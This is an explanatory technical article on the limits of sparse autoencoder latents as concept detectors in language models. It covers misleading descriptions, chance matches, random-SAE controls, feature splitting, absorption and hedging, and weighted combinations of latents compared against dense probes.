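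A latent's automatic description can omit the concept it recognises. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the best latent for recognising places in Italy, number 50817, had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A search for "Italy" would not have found it. Perhaps the example texts contained author lists with Italian surnames. Another latent recognised clickbait headlines with an AUC of 0.967, but GPT-4o described it as firing on events, activities or items in particular places, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet connected it with attractions and tourism.

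A description can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit from an earlier study that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" got a high score, because the score depended mainly on covering the cases where the unit fired. Someone who used that unit to detect the word "stop" would miss most uses of the word. Gao and colleagues expect such errors to become more severe as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

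Descriptions are still useful for suggesting candidate latents and spotting suspicious ones. But even a latent that scores well on labelled data can miss the concept in other data. The latent that identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English did not fire on its French translation.

### Matches by chance

When a search covers many latents, the best one may match the labels only by chance. This risk, the multiple-comparison problem, is much greater for some scores than for others. Suppose the search used the 200 French-city texts. A latent that fired on 42 of them at random would include 40 or more positives about twice in a trillion tries, so even a search over 131,000 latents is very unlikely to produce the Paris latent's result by luck. A latent that fired on 90 texts at random would include 52 or more positives about 3% of the time. Among 131,000 such latents, about 4,000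 would do at least as well as the France latent, so the France latent's score alone is almost no evidence that it has anything to do with French cities.

Testing on new texts detects this kind of luck, but a latent can still match the concept on new texts for reasons unrelated to what the SAE learned. Suppose $\delta$ is the average activation vector of positive texts minus that of negative texts. Almost any random direction overlaps slightly with $\delta$, and among many random directions, some will overlap more. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, the best of 73,728 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with $\delta$ (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). This overlap is small, but it persists on new texts and may be enough to classify some of them correctly.

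### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well partly random SAEs do on the one-latent test. They trained ordinary SAEs on one layer of Llama-3-8B and two layers of Gemma-2-2B, then trained versions with some parts fixed at or kept near random values. In one version, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In another, the decoder directions could change, but their cosine similarity to their random starting values had to stay at 0.8 or above. In a third, the encoder directions were random and fixed, and training adjusted only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

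For each of several concepts, covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics, they trained a probe on the latent with the largest mean difference. The table gives the average accuracy, where guessing would score 0.50. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the highest scores across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent. For fixed decoders and encoders, they drew the random directions in two ways, and the table shows the better result.

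| Model and layer | SAE type | Fully trained | Random decoder | Nearly random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.652 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.758 | 0.722 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.727 | 0.736 | 0.701 |
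| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.685 | 0.768 | 0.682 |

The paper's headline comparison, 0.69 against 0.72, comes from the first row. Korznikov and colleagues say that the random versions "match" the trained SAEs, which is too strong for the table as a whole. Across all their variants, with three training runs each, the trained SAE had the higher average in all 30 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 21. At layer 19, the trained SAE scored 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the best random version.

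The random decoder is also a weak control for a detector, because training could still adjust the encoder freely. The random encoder is the relevant comparison. It did clearly worse, but its best latents still achieved 61% to 80% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. An accuracy of about 0.7 on this test is therefore poor evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a rejection of SAEs. The results don't show that trained latents are no better than random ones, and averages over several concepts are weak evidence about an individual latent. An AUC of 0.989 for Italian places looks much higher than a random encoder would produce, but it isn't directly comparable to accuracy on other datasets. Confirming the difference would require testing a random encoder on the same places.

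Readable descriptions are no more reliable as evidence. Automatic descriptions of BatchTopK latents predicted when the latents fired with an accuracy of 0.88 for the SAE with the nearly random decoder, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

A separate experiment suggests that some concepts may have no latent. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of these directions, and the fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common ones. Real activations may behave differently, but a builder looking for a rare concept may find only a loosely related latent.

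### Shuffled labels and a random encoder

Each of the two kinds of misleading match needs its own control. To measure the role of luck, the builder shuffles the labels across all the texts and repeats the whole procedure, including the shortlist, the choice of latent and the threshold. Doing this a few hundred times gives a range of best training scores for meaningless labels. If the real search's best training score does not beat at least 95% of these, luck could explain its result. The test AUCs from the shuffled runs should average 0.5. A higher average means that test labels have leaked into the search.

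To find out how much the SAE's training contributes, the builder keeps the real labels and replaces the SAE with a random one. Detection uses only the encoder, so the builder doesn't need to train a decoder. The builder only has to draw as many random encoder directions as the SAE has latents, set each bias so that the new latents fire about as often as the real ones, and run the same search. The builder then compares the test AUCs of the selected latents, ideally over several random draws. Korznikov and colleagues recommend a version that takes more compute, in which all three of their partly random SAEs are trained on the same data as the real one. Their protocol doesn't include shuffled labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used both controls. As Kantamneni and colleagues recount, it randomised both the model and the labels and found that many aspects of the explanations stayed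 the same.

If a latent clearly beats the shuffled-label control but not the random-encoder control, the model's activations contain information about the concept, and the latent can still sort texts as well as its test score indicates. But the builder can't claim that the SAE has learned a unit for French cities, since a random direction would have done as well.

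## Why a concept can be spread over several latents

In the French-city example, the best single latent finds only 40% of the positives, although the three latents together could find most of them. Training can produce this result in several ways, and it helps to know which one occurred because a wider SAE can fix one problem and make another worse.

### Splitting

A larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a small one has a single broad latent. In the best-known case, from the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, San Francisco had one latent in the SAE with 1 million latents, two in the SAE with 4 million and eleven in the SAE with 34 million (recounted in Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*).

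Dividing a latent into several can lower the loss. Suppose half the texts about San Francisco concern its landmarks and half its technology firms. Their activation vectors are $c + u$ and $c - u$, where $c$ has length 1 and $u$ is perpendicular to $c$ with length 0.5. A single latent with the decoder direction $c$ leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every text. Two latents with the directions $c + u$ and $c - u$ leave no error, and each text still activates only one. A general San Francisco latent plus extra latents for the details would also remove the error, but two latents would fire on each text, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

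A small SAE can usually lower its loss more by using a spare latent for a common pattern it doesn't yet reconstruct at all than by dividing a pattern that already has a latent. In a large SAE, the common patterns already have latents, so more of the remaining gain comes from dividing each pattern among several latents.

The pieces of a split latent fire on different examples and together cover the concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They count a split when a probe on $k+1$ latents has an F1 score more than 0.03 above that of a probe on $k$ latents. In clear cases the increase was between 0.05 and 0.1. Another sign of a split is that a smaller SAE on the same layer has a single latent for the whole concept. This kind of splitting does little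 harm if the builder finds all the pieces.

Finding a concept's latents by their descriptions can be difficult. Ronge and colleagues found five latents whose automatic descriptions mention coffee in a public SAE on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each latent, they chose ten terms that suited its description, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the one about cafés. They then rescaled the activations and added up how strongly each latent responded to each list.

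| Latent's description | Terms for drinks | Terms for coffee in general | Terms for coffee experiences | Terms for cafés | Terms for cultural significance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
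| coffee's cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

If the descriptions were accurate, each list should activate its own latent most strongly, but only two of the five did. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the descriptions can't be used to tell the latents apart, and suggest that most of the latents are pieces of one split cluster. With ten terms per list, the test can't distinguish redundant pieces from badly described ones. At least one of the five latents doesn't seem to be part of a coffee cluster. The "drinks" latent fires on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

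### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because a general latent remains and seems to cover the whole concept. Chanin and colleagues describe it as a problem of hierarchies, in which one property always comes with another. For example, a text about Paris is always also about France.

Let $f$ and $p$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, with $f$ for France and $p$ for Paris. A text about some other part of France has the vector $f$, and a text about Paris has the vector $f + p$. With one clean latent for each direction, the first text activates the France latent at 1, and the second activates both latents at 1, for a total activation of 2.

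If the Paris latent instead has the decoder direction $f + p$, it adds the France part as well. If the France latent also has the encoder row $f - p$, its score on a text about Paris is $(f-p)\cdot(f+p) = 1 - 1 = 0$, so it does not activate. The Paris latent alone then reconstructs the text perfectly, with a total activation of 1. If 40 of every 100 texts about France are about Paris, the summed activation falls from 140 to 100 and the reconstruction error stays at zero.

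Chanin and colleagues prove the general case. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption), let $q_1$ be the share of inputs with both properties, and let $q_2$ be the share with only the general one. The average activation of the two latents is

$$q_1(2 - \delta) + q_2,$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. In this proof the Paris latent's decoder direction becomes longer. If training keeps all decoder directions at length 1, the Paris latent has to fire at 1.41 instead of 1, but that is still below 2. A Top-K SAE has no penalty on activations, but silencing the France latent frees one of the $k$ places for some other latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Top-K SAEs too.

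Absorption also appeared in a small experiment with four artificial properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second occurred only together with the first, the latent for the first property did not fire on inputs that had both. Absorption was partial when the second property came with the first 95% of the time: the first latent still fired on inputs that had both, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. A threshold of 0.8 on that latent would miss those inputs.

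Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using spelling, where the correct label for any token is obvious and the hierarchy is exact. For example, "short" always starts with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with worked examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each of the 26 letters, they trained a dense probe on the activation vectors at the word's token and picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. They did this with a full set of public SAEs, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, and later with their own SAEs on two other small models.

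No SAE matched the dense probes. One latent for words starting with S, number 6510 on layer 3, had an F1 score of 0.81 and fired on most such words, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fired instead, and its examples were all variants of "short". The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 does.

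Two interventions showed that, on the word "short", the model got information about the first letter from latent 1085, the latent for that word. Setting this latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

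To calculate their absorption rate, they count the tokens on which none of the latents for a letter fire and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect. They divide this count by the number of tokens the probe correctly classifies as starting with the letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and the rate was higher in wider and in sparser SAEs. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out cases where the general latent fires weakly or where several latents share its role. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token. First letters are an unusually strict hierarchy, so the rates for topics such as French cities could be quite different.

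The clearest sign of absorption is that one specific latent fires on most of the cases a general latent misses. In the French-city example, the France latent misses 48 positives, and the Paris latent fires on 40 of them. A builder can then check whether the specific latent's decoder direction overlaps with a dense probe for the general concept, as in the case of "short".

### Parent and child latents

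One response to absorption is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns child latents to parent latents during training and lets a child fire only when its parent fires. If "Paris" were a child of "France", the Paris latent could fire only when the France latent also fired. The loss also measures how well the top-level latents reconstruct the input alone, and again as each lower level is added. This forces the parents to represent the general part of the meaning.

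Cao and colleagues also show that parent and child latents are hard to identify in an ordinary SAE. The usual method calls one latent the parent of another if it fires nearly every time the other does. This test labelled a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the first latent fired very weakly on political words. Another latent, which fired on a fifth of all tokens and had no clear meaning, was labelled the parent of many unrelated latents. The test can also miss real pairs, since complete absorption stops the France latent from firing with the Paris latent.

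They therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to detect when the child fires, and require both decoder directions to be among the five most similar to the probe's direction. Many more pairs met both conditions in Tree SAEs than in the other designs they tested. On splitting and absorption, Tree SAEs did better than a Top-K SAE and about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design that also trains subsets of the latents to reconstruct the input.

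The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, a very small and old model. The Tree SAEs had many dead latents, which never fire, and some of the learned pairs still failed the second condition.

### Hedging

Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different failure that comes from the reconstruction error. When an SAE has fewer latents than the model has properties, and some of those properties are correlated, the SAE mixes the correlated properties in one latent.

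Suppose an SAE has a latent for French cities but none for wine, and 60% of texts about French cities also mention wine. Let the two properties have strength 1 and directions at right angles. If the latent's decoder direction is purely "French city", the average squared error on texts about French cities is 0.6, because the reconstruction always omits wine. If the direction includes 0.6 of the wine direction, the average falls to 0.24. Every one of these texts now has some error, but the largest squared error falls from 1 to 0.36. The encoder also changes to reduce error. When a text mentions wine but no French city, firing the mixed latent at 0.44 reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.74. The latent therefore becomes a detector of French cities that also fires weakly on wine.

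A concept can be spread over several such latents, none of them clean. The sign is a latent whose false positives mostly come from one related topic, and which becomes more precise in a wider SAE. Chanin and colleagues think SAEs on language models almost certainly meet both conditions for hedging, and suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than supervised methods. Their theory and experiments show that hedging becomes more severe as SAEs become narrower. Absorption becomes more common as they become wider, so no choice of size avoids both.

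### Concepts with several dimensions

A latent has a single decoder direction, so its activation can represent how strongly something is present but not which variety it is. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found concepts that need more than one direction. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on one circle and the months on another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles in calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

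If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. A latent whose encoder points at Monday gives Monday a score of 1 and Sunday and Tuesday 0.62, so with a bias of −0.7 it fires on Monday alone. Seven latents like this cover the circle. But no single latent within the plane can represent "a day of the week", because a latent fires on one side of a straight line, and any side that contains all seven days also contains the centre, where texts that mention no day would lie. A single latent can represent the general concept only if the model also has a direction outside the plane for days in general.

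If a concept's activations form a continuous curve, there is no natural number of latents for representing it. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points from a whole circle. The loss kept falling as they added latents, up to several dozen, with each latent covering a shorter arc. They worry that a common curve could take up latents that would otherwise go to rarer concepts.

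Michaud and colleagues model this by assuming that the loss on a curve with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$ and that the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found grows more slowly than the number of latents. In one simulation with a single curve whose loss fell slowly, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts. They leave open whether this happens in real models. When the artificial points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped improving after the first few latents were added. If real activations vary in the same way, the problem could be small.

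The AI company Goodfire has tried replacing single directions with subspaces. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun (2026) group directions into blocks and let only a few blocks be active at once. The size of a block's activation shows whether the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variety of the concept it is. On artificial data with known curves, the method recovered the curves' shapes much better than an SAE did, even when the comparison used the SAE's best latents.

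In experiments on DINOv3, an image model, most concepts used two to four dimensions, although each block allowed 16. One block followed an arch from its base to its top. These results are for image models only. Text concepts may need fewer dimensions, because images show a three-dimensional world from many angles.

A builder can recognise a concept of this kind by a group of latents with similar decoder directions that fire one after another as an attribute changes. In an older image model, for example, individual latents respond to curves at different angles, while a single block covers the full range of angles.

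### The shape of a latent's response

Even a one-dimensional concept can need several latents, because a ReLU latent fires on a half-space, the region to one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents temperature along one direction, with cold at 0, lukewarm at 1 and hot at 2. A latent along this direction that fires on "lukewarm" also fires on "hot", and one in the opposite direction that fires on "lukewarm" also fires on "cold". Each latent has only one threshold, so picking out "lukewarm" alone takes two latents.

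*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the shape of the region in which a latent responds for several types of SAE. ReLU and JumpReLU latents respond on half-spaces, so they suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. A Top-K latent fires only when its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, so it responds in a wedge around its direction. In tests on artificial clusters, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had low F1 scores for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. Top-K SAEs also had trouble reconstructing concepts with more than $k$ dimensions, because too few latents could fire.

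Hindupur and colleagues propose an SAE called SpaDE, which measures the distance from an input to a learned point instead of projecting the input onto a direction. Its latents can respond in a closed region around that point, and SpaDE had high F1 scores on both kinds of cluster. They found similar differences in a small model of formal languages and an image model, but these results do not yet show that topics in large language models have such shapes.

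Plotting a latent's activation against the labels can reveal this problem. If the positives have intermediate activations, with negatives both above and below them, no single threshold will separate the two groups. If a dense linear probe also does badly but a nonlinear classifier on the same vectors does well, a likely cause is the way the model represents the concept.

### A fault in the SAE or a compound concept

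These explanations mostly treat the spread as a defect of the SAE, on the assumption that there is a correct set of units and a better SAE would have one latent for each. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this assumption in two ways. First, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Then they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many latents were combinations of simpler parts. Chanin and colleagues cite a latent for Einstein that broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

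The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, and the latents of the larger ones could be divided further. So whether "French cities" has its own latent depends partly on the SAE size chosen. Leask and colleagues recommend either using other methods to find units or choosing an SAE size that suits the task.

A concept may also be spread over several latents simply because it is a compound. "French city" combines "in France" and "is a city", and a model may not need a separate unit for the combination. In that case, a good SAE should spread the concept over two latents. The French-city example contains both problems, which can be separated. If a repair stopped the absorption, the 42 texts that activate the Paris latent would also activate the France and cities latents.

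| Rule | Positives, before | Negatives, before | Positives, after | Negatives, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| France fires | 52 | 38 | 92 | 40 |
| cities fires | 51 | 43 | 91 | 45 |
| France and cities both fire | 48 | 3 | 88 | 5 |

The repair makes the pair of latents an excellent detector, but the France latent alone would still have a precision of only 70%, because it would fire on French pension law. That part of the spread comes from the human concept, so a better SAE should not be expected to remove it.

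Researchers have had a similar disagreement about feature splitting. Anthropic's early SAEs had separate latents for the word "the" in different kinds of mathematical writing, and wider SAEs drew finer distinctions. Its researchers suggested that the model might contain even finer distinctions, which the SAEs were gradually approaching. Till (2024) argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the model more likely has one direction for "the" and another for mathematical prose, and that the SAE gives the combination its own latent because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two.

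Till proposes checking whether the direction for "the in mathematical prose" is close to a weighted sum of the directions for "the" and "mathematical prose". If it is, and the same holds for many other groups, splitting is probably an artefact of the SAE. To find the simpler directions, Till suggests adding a penalty for similar decoder directions. A reader who tried this on a one-layer model reported that the reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, but this doesn't establish that the model uses the resulting directions.

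For a particular concept, a dense probe is a more direct test. The builder trains it on French cities other than Paris and tests it on texts about Paris. If it detects them while the France and cities latents are inactive, the model has a shared direction that the SAE has divided up. If it fails, the model may represent Paris separately. A probe can also succeed by using information that the model does not use, so an intervention like the one on "short" makes the case stronger. That intervention traced the latent's effect on the model's preference for the correct letter to the shared direction. Comparing SAEs of different widths and sparsity levels provides weaker evidence. Pieces that appear or disappear as these settings change probably come from the SAE, although retraining with the same settings also changes many latents.

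Such evidence can change how we interpret the days of the week. Engels and colleagues reported that the circles represent time continuously, with earlier and later hours shifting a day towards its neighbours. If so, seven separate latents would break up a single continuous quantity. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, whether the stretches between the days have any meaning in the model.

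Moving the activation vector around the circle of weekdays in equal steps at an early layer changed the later layers little near each day and quickly between days, so the effect resembled seven steps. Mentioning a time of day shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, about as much as phrases about the weather did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

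When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the vector mostly moved from one of them towards the centre, so uncertain prompts didn't fill the gaps between days either. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding text, the vectors from nearly 33,000 web page excerpts formed seven clusters.

On this evidence, a separate latent for each day would match the model's own states. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others, and that part of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the names of the days. Days are also discrete, and Gupta and colleagues have not run the same tests on a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, where a set of narrow latents could still be an artefact.

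## Representing a concept with a weighted set of latents

When an SAE spreads a concept over several latents, a weighted sum can combine them into a single score. In the French-city example, suppose the builder counts each latent as 1 if it fires and 0 if it does not. The builder gives the France latent a weight of 1, the Paris latent 2 and the cities latent 1, and accepts every text whose total is at least 2. A text about Paris reaches 2 through the Paris latent alone, and a text about Marseille reaches it through the France and cities latents together. Texts about French pension law or traffic in Lagos total only 1, so the builder rejects them.

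| Rule | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paris fires | 69% | 95% (40 of 42) | 40% | 0.69 |
| France fires | 57% | 58% (52 of 90) | 52% | 0.57 |
| Weighted total of at least 2 | 91.5% | 95% (88 of 93) | 88% | 0.90 |

The weighted rule finds more than twice as many positives as the Paris latent, at almost the same precision. Of the 12 positives it misses, five activate none of the three latents, so no choice of weights could separate them from the 20 negatives that also activate none. If only 1 text in 100 is about a French city, the weighted rule's precision falls to 15% and the Paris latent's to 17%.

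Researchers combined units in this way before SAEs became common. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared single filters (the units of an image network) with learned weighted combinations of them, and found that most concepts needed several filters. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied the neurons of language models with k-sparse probes, which are classifiers that may use only $k$ units. With $k = 1$, the probe picks out the best single neuron. Applying the method to an SAE means replacing the neurons with latents.

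### Fitting the weights

Hand-set weights work for three latents but not for a shortlist of 128. The usual method is logistic regression with an L1 penalty. For $n$ training texts with labels $y_j$ and pooled activations $z_j$, it finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[-y_j\log p_j-(1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\Big]+\lambda\sum_{i\in S}\lvert w_i\rvert,\qquad p_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z_j+b)}}.$$

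The first part is large when the classifier gives a low probability to the correct label. The second part is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it does not penalize $b$.

This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. A latent gets a nonzero weight only if moving that weight away from zero lowers the first part of the objective by more than $\lambda$ per unit. A penalty on squared weights doesn't have this effect because it grows very slowly near zero, so every latent can keep a small weight.

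When all weights are zero and half the texts are positive, adding weight to a latent reduces the loss at a rate equal to a quarter of the latent's mean difference. The Paris latent's mean difference is 0.38, so its weight stays at zero until $\lambda$ drops below 0.095. Once its weight is nonzero, the rates for the other latents change. For the 200 French-city texts, the penalty selects latents as follows.

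| $\lambda$ | Latents with a nonzero weight |
|---|---|
| above 0.095 | none |
| 0.057 to 0.095 | Paris |
| 0.049 to 0.057 | Paris and France |
| below 0.049 | Paris, France and cities |

With no penalty, the fitted weights are 7.5 for Paris, 3.2 for France and 3.0 for cities, with $b = -4.5$. They are close to a multiple of the hand-set weights and lead to the same decision on every text. A heavy penalty would have left only the Paris latent, with its 40% recall, so a rule with fewer latents isn't necessarily a better description of the concept.

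The penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. A latent that fires at 0.1 needs a weight 100 times larger than one that fires at 10 to contribute the same amount, so its penalty is 100 times larger. Dividing each latent's activations by their standard deviation on the training texts removes this difference. A value of $\lambda$ that works in one program may not work in another, because some programs average the loss over the texts and others sum it.

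The builder uses the validation set to choose the shortlist length $k$ and the penalty $\lambda$. Kantamneni and colleagues took the top $k$ latents by mean difference, tried ten penalties evenly spaced on a log scale from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$, and kept the one with the best validation AUC. When they varied $k$ from 1 to 512, AUC rose with almost every increase on nearly all of their datasets, mostly gradually but sometimes with a sharp jump at one value. They settled on $k = 16$ for probes that a person could read and $k = 128$ for performance. A builder who wants a readable rule can plot validation AUC against $k$ and stop where the curve flattens.

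The L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't set to zero. If the penalty was used only to choose the latents, the builder can refit the weights of the chosen latents with little or no penalty.

### The union of precise latents

A simpler rule, which requires no fitting, uses every latent that is precise enough for the concept and accepts an input when any of them fires. Since activations are never negative, this is a weighted set in which every weight is 1 and $b$ is 0.

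Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used this rule on a small network that plays a game. The network sorts circles, stars, squares and triangles into four buckets, and one of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts which shape. The network learns only whether the game accepted each move. The concepts are facts about a move, such as "the network chose a star" or "the network chose bucket 2". For a concept $c$ and a minimum precision $\tau$, the group contains every latent $i$ with

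$$P(c = 1 \mid z_i > 0) \ge \tau.$$

The table gives the results for $\tau = 0.8$. Group precision is the precision of the whole union.

| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.892 | 0.617 |

Every latent in a group has a precision of at least 0.8, yet the groups average 0.617 because their latents tend to fire on the same positives but different negatives. If two latents fire on the same 80 positives, and each also fires on 20 negatives that the other doesn't, each has a precision of 80%, but their union has 80 positives and 40 negatives, a precision of 67%. Tan and colleagues also note that a union can hide redundancy, because high recall doesn't show how many of the latents were needed. Their result may overstate how well ordinary SAEs perform, since they trained theirs partly to predict the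 network's choice of action, which is closely related to the concepts they tested.

A union suits a concept that the SAE has split into clean pieces, such as separate latents for lowercase and capital "L". It can't require two conditions at once, such as "France" and "cities". In the French-city example, only the Paris latent has a precision above the 0.8 minimum, so the union's recall is 40%. Lowering the minimum precision to 0.55 adds the France latent, which raises the union's recall to 92% but cuts its precision to 70%.

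### Reading the weights

In a fitted rule, latent $i$ contributes $w_i z_i$ to a text's score, which is the logarithm of the odds that the text is positive. If $z_i$ is 0 or 1, the latent's firing multiplies the odds by $e^{w_i}$. If $z_i$ is an activation strength, a small weight on a latent that fires at 50 can affect the score more than a large weight on one that fires at 0.1, so the contributions are a better guide to each latent's effect than the weights.

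A surprising weight can reflect a pattern in the training data. Bricken and colleagues often found a large negative weight, which counts towards "harmless", on a latent that fires on formatting instructions for academic papers. This latent was active in 10–15% of the texts in three of their synthetic datasets, and most of those texts were harmless. The classifier had therefore learned a real correlation, though formatting has little to do with whether a request about a pathogen is dangerous.

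Weights are easy to misread because each one depends on the other latents in the rule. Suppose a rule for French cities uses only a France latent and a wine latent, and the training texts divide as follows.

| Latents that fire | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| France and wine | 30 | 20 |
| France only | 60 | 10 |
| neither | 10 | 70 |

The wine latent fires on 30 positives and 20 negatives, so by itself it is evidence for the concept, but its fitted weight is −1.4. Among texts that activate the France latent, the odds of a French city are 6 to 1 when the wine latent is inactive and 1.5 to 1 when it is active, perhaps because many of the wine texts are about vineyards in the countryside. The negative weight correctly adjusts the France latent's evidence, but it doesn't mean that texts about French cities rarely mention wine.

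Correlated latents also make weights unstable. Suppose the SAE had a second Paris latent that fired on the same 42 texts as the first. If the pair's total weight is 7.5, then weights of 7.5 and 0, 3.75 and 3.75, or 10 and −2.5 all give the same predictions. The L1 penalty rules out the last pair, because its absolute values add up to 12.5, but is equal for the other two. Real latents are rarely exact copies, so how the weight is divided depends on the few texts where they differ, and a new sample of training texts can move all of the weight from one latent to the other. The builder can detect this by refitting the rule on resampled training texts. If the individual weights vary but their total is stable, only the total is worth interpreting.

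The weight of a latent also depends on faults elsewhere in the SAE. The Paris latent has a weight of 7.5 because the France and cities latents don't fire on the 42 texts about Paris, so the whole score comes from the Paris latent. If the absorption were fixed and all three latents fired on those texts, the same regression would give the Paris latent a weight of only 1.3, even though it would still fire on the same texts and mean the same thing.

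### Weighted sets against dense probes

A weighted set usually beats a single latent, but another option is to skip the SAE and train a dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. Some questions were hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one half of a prompt logically implied the other. The main experiments used the last token's activation vector in Gemma-2-9B and SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The number of latents hardly affected the results, but SAEs with more active latents per token gave better probes, so the team used the least sparse SAE of each size.

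They expected the latents to help most where a dense probe is hard to train. With ten labelled texts, a classifier that weights 16 meaningful latents should be less likely to go wrong than one that weights 3,584 raw numbers. They therefore tested four difficult conditions: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the kind of input.

Their main comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows", imitates a builder who can choose among several methods. The builder starts with five kinds of dense probe: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each dataset, the builder picks the method with the best validation AUC and records its test AUC. Then the builder adds the SAE probes to the candidates and repeats the choice. If $P$ is the set of dense methods and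 $P'$ also contains the SAE probes, the value of having an SAE is

$$\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P'}-\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P}.$$

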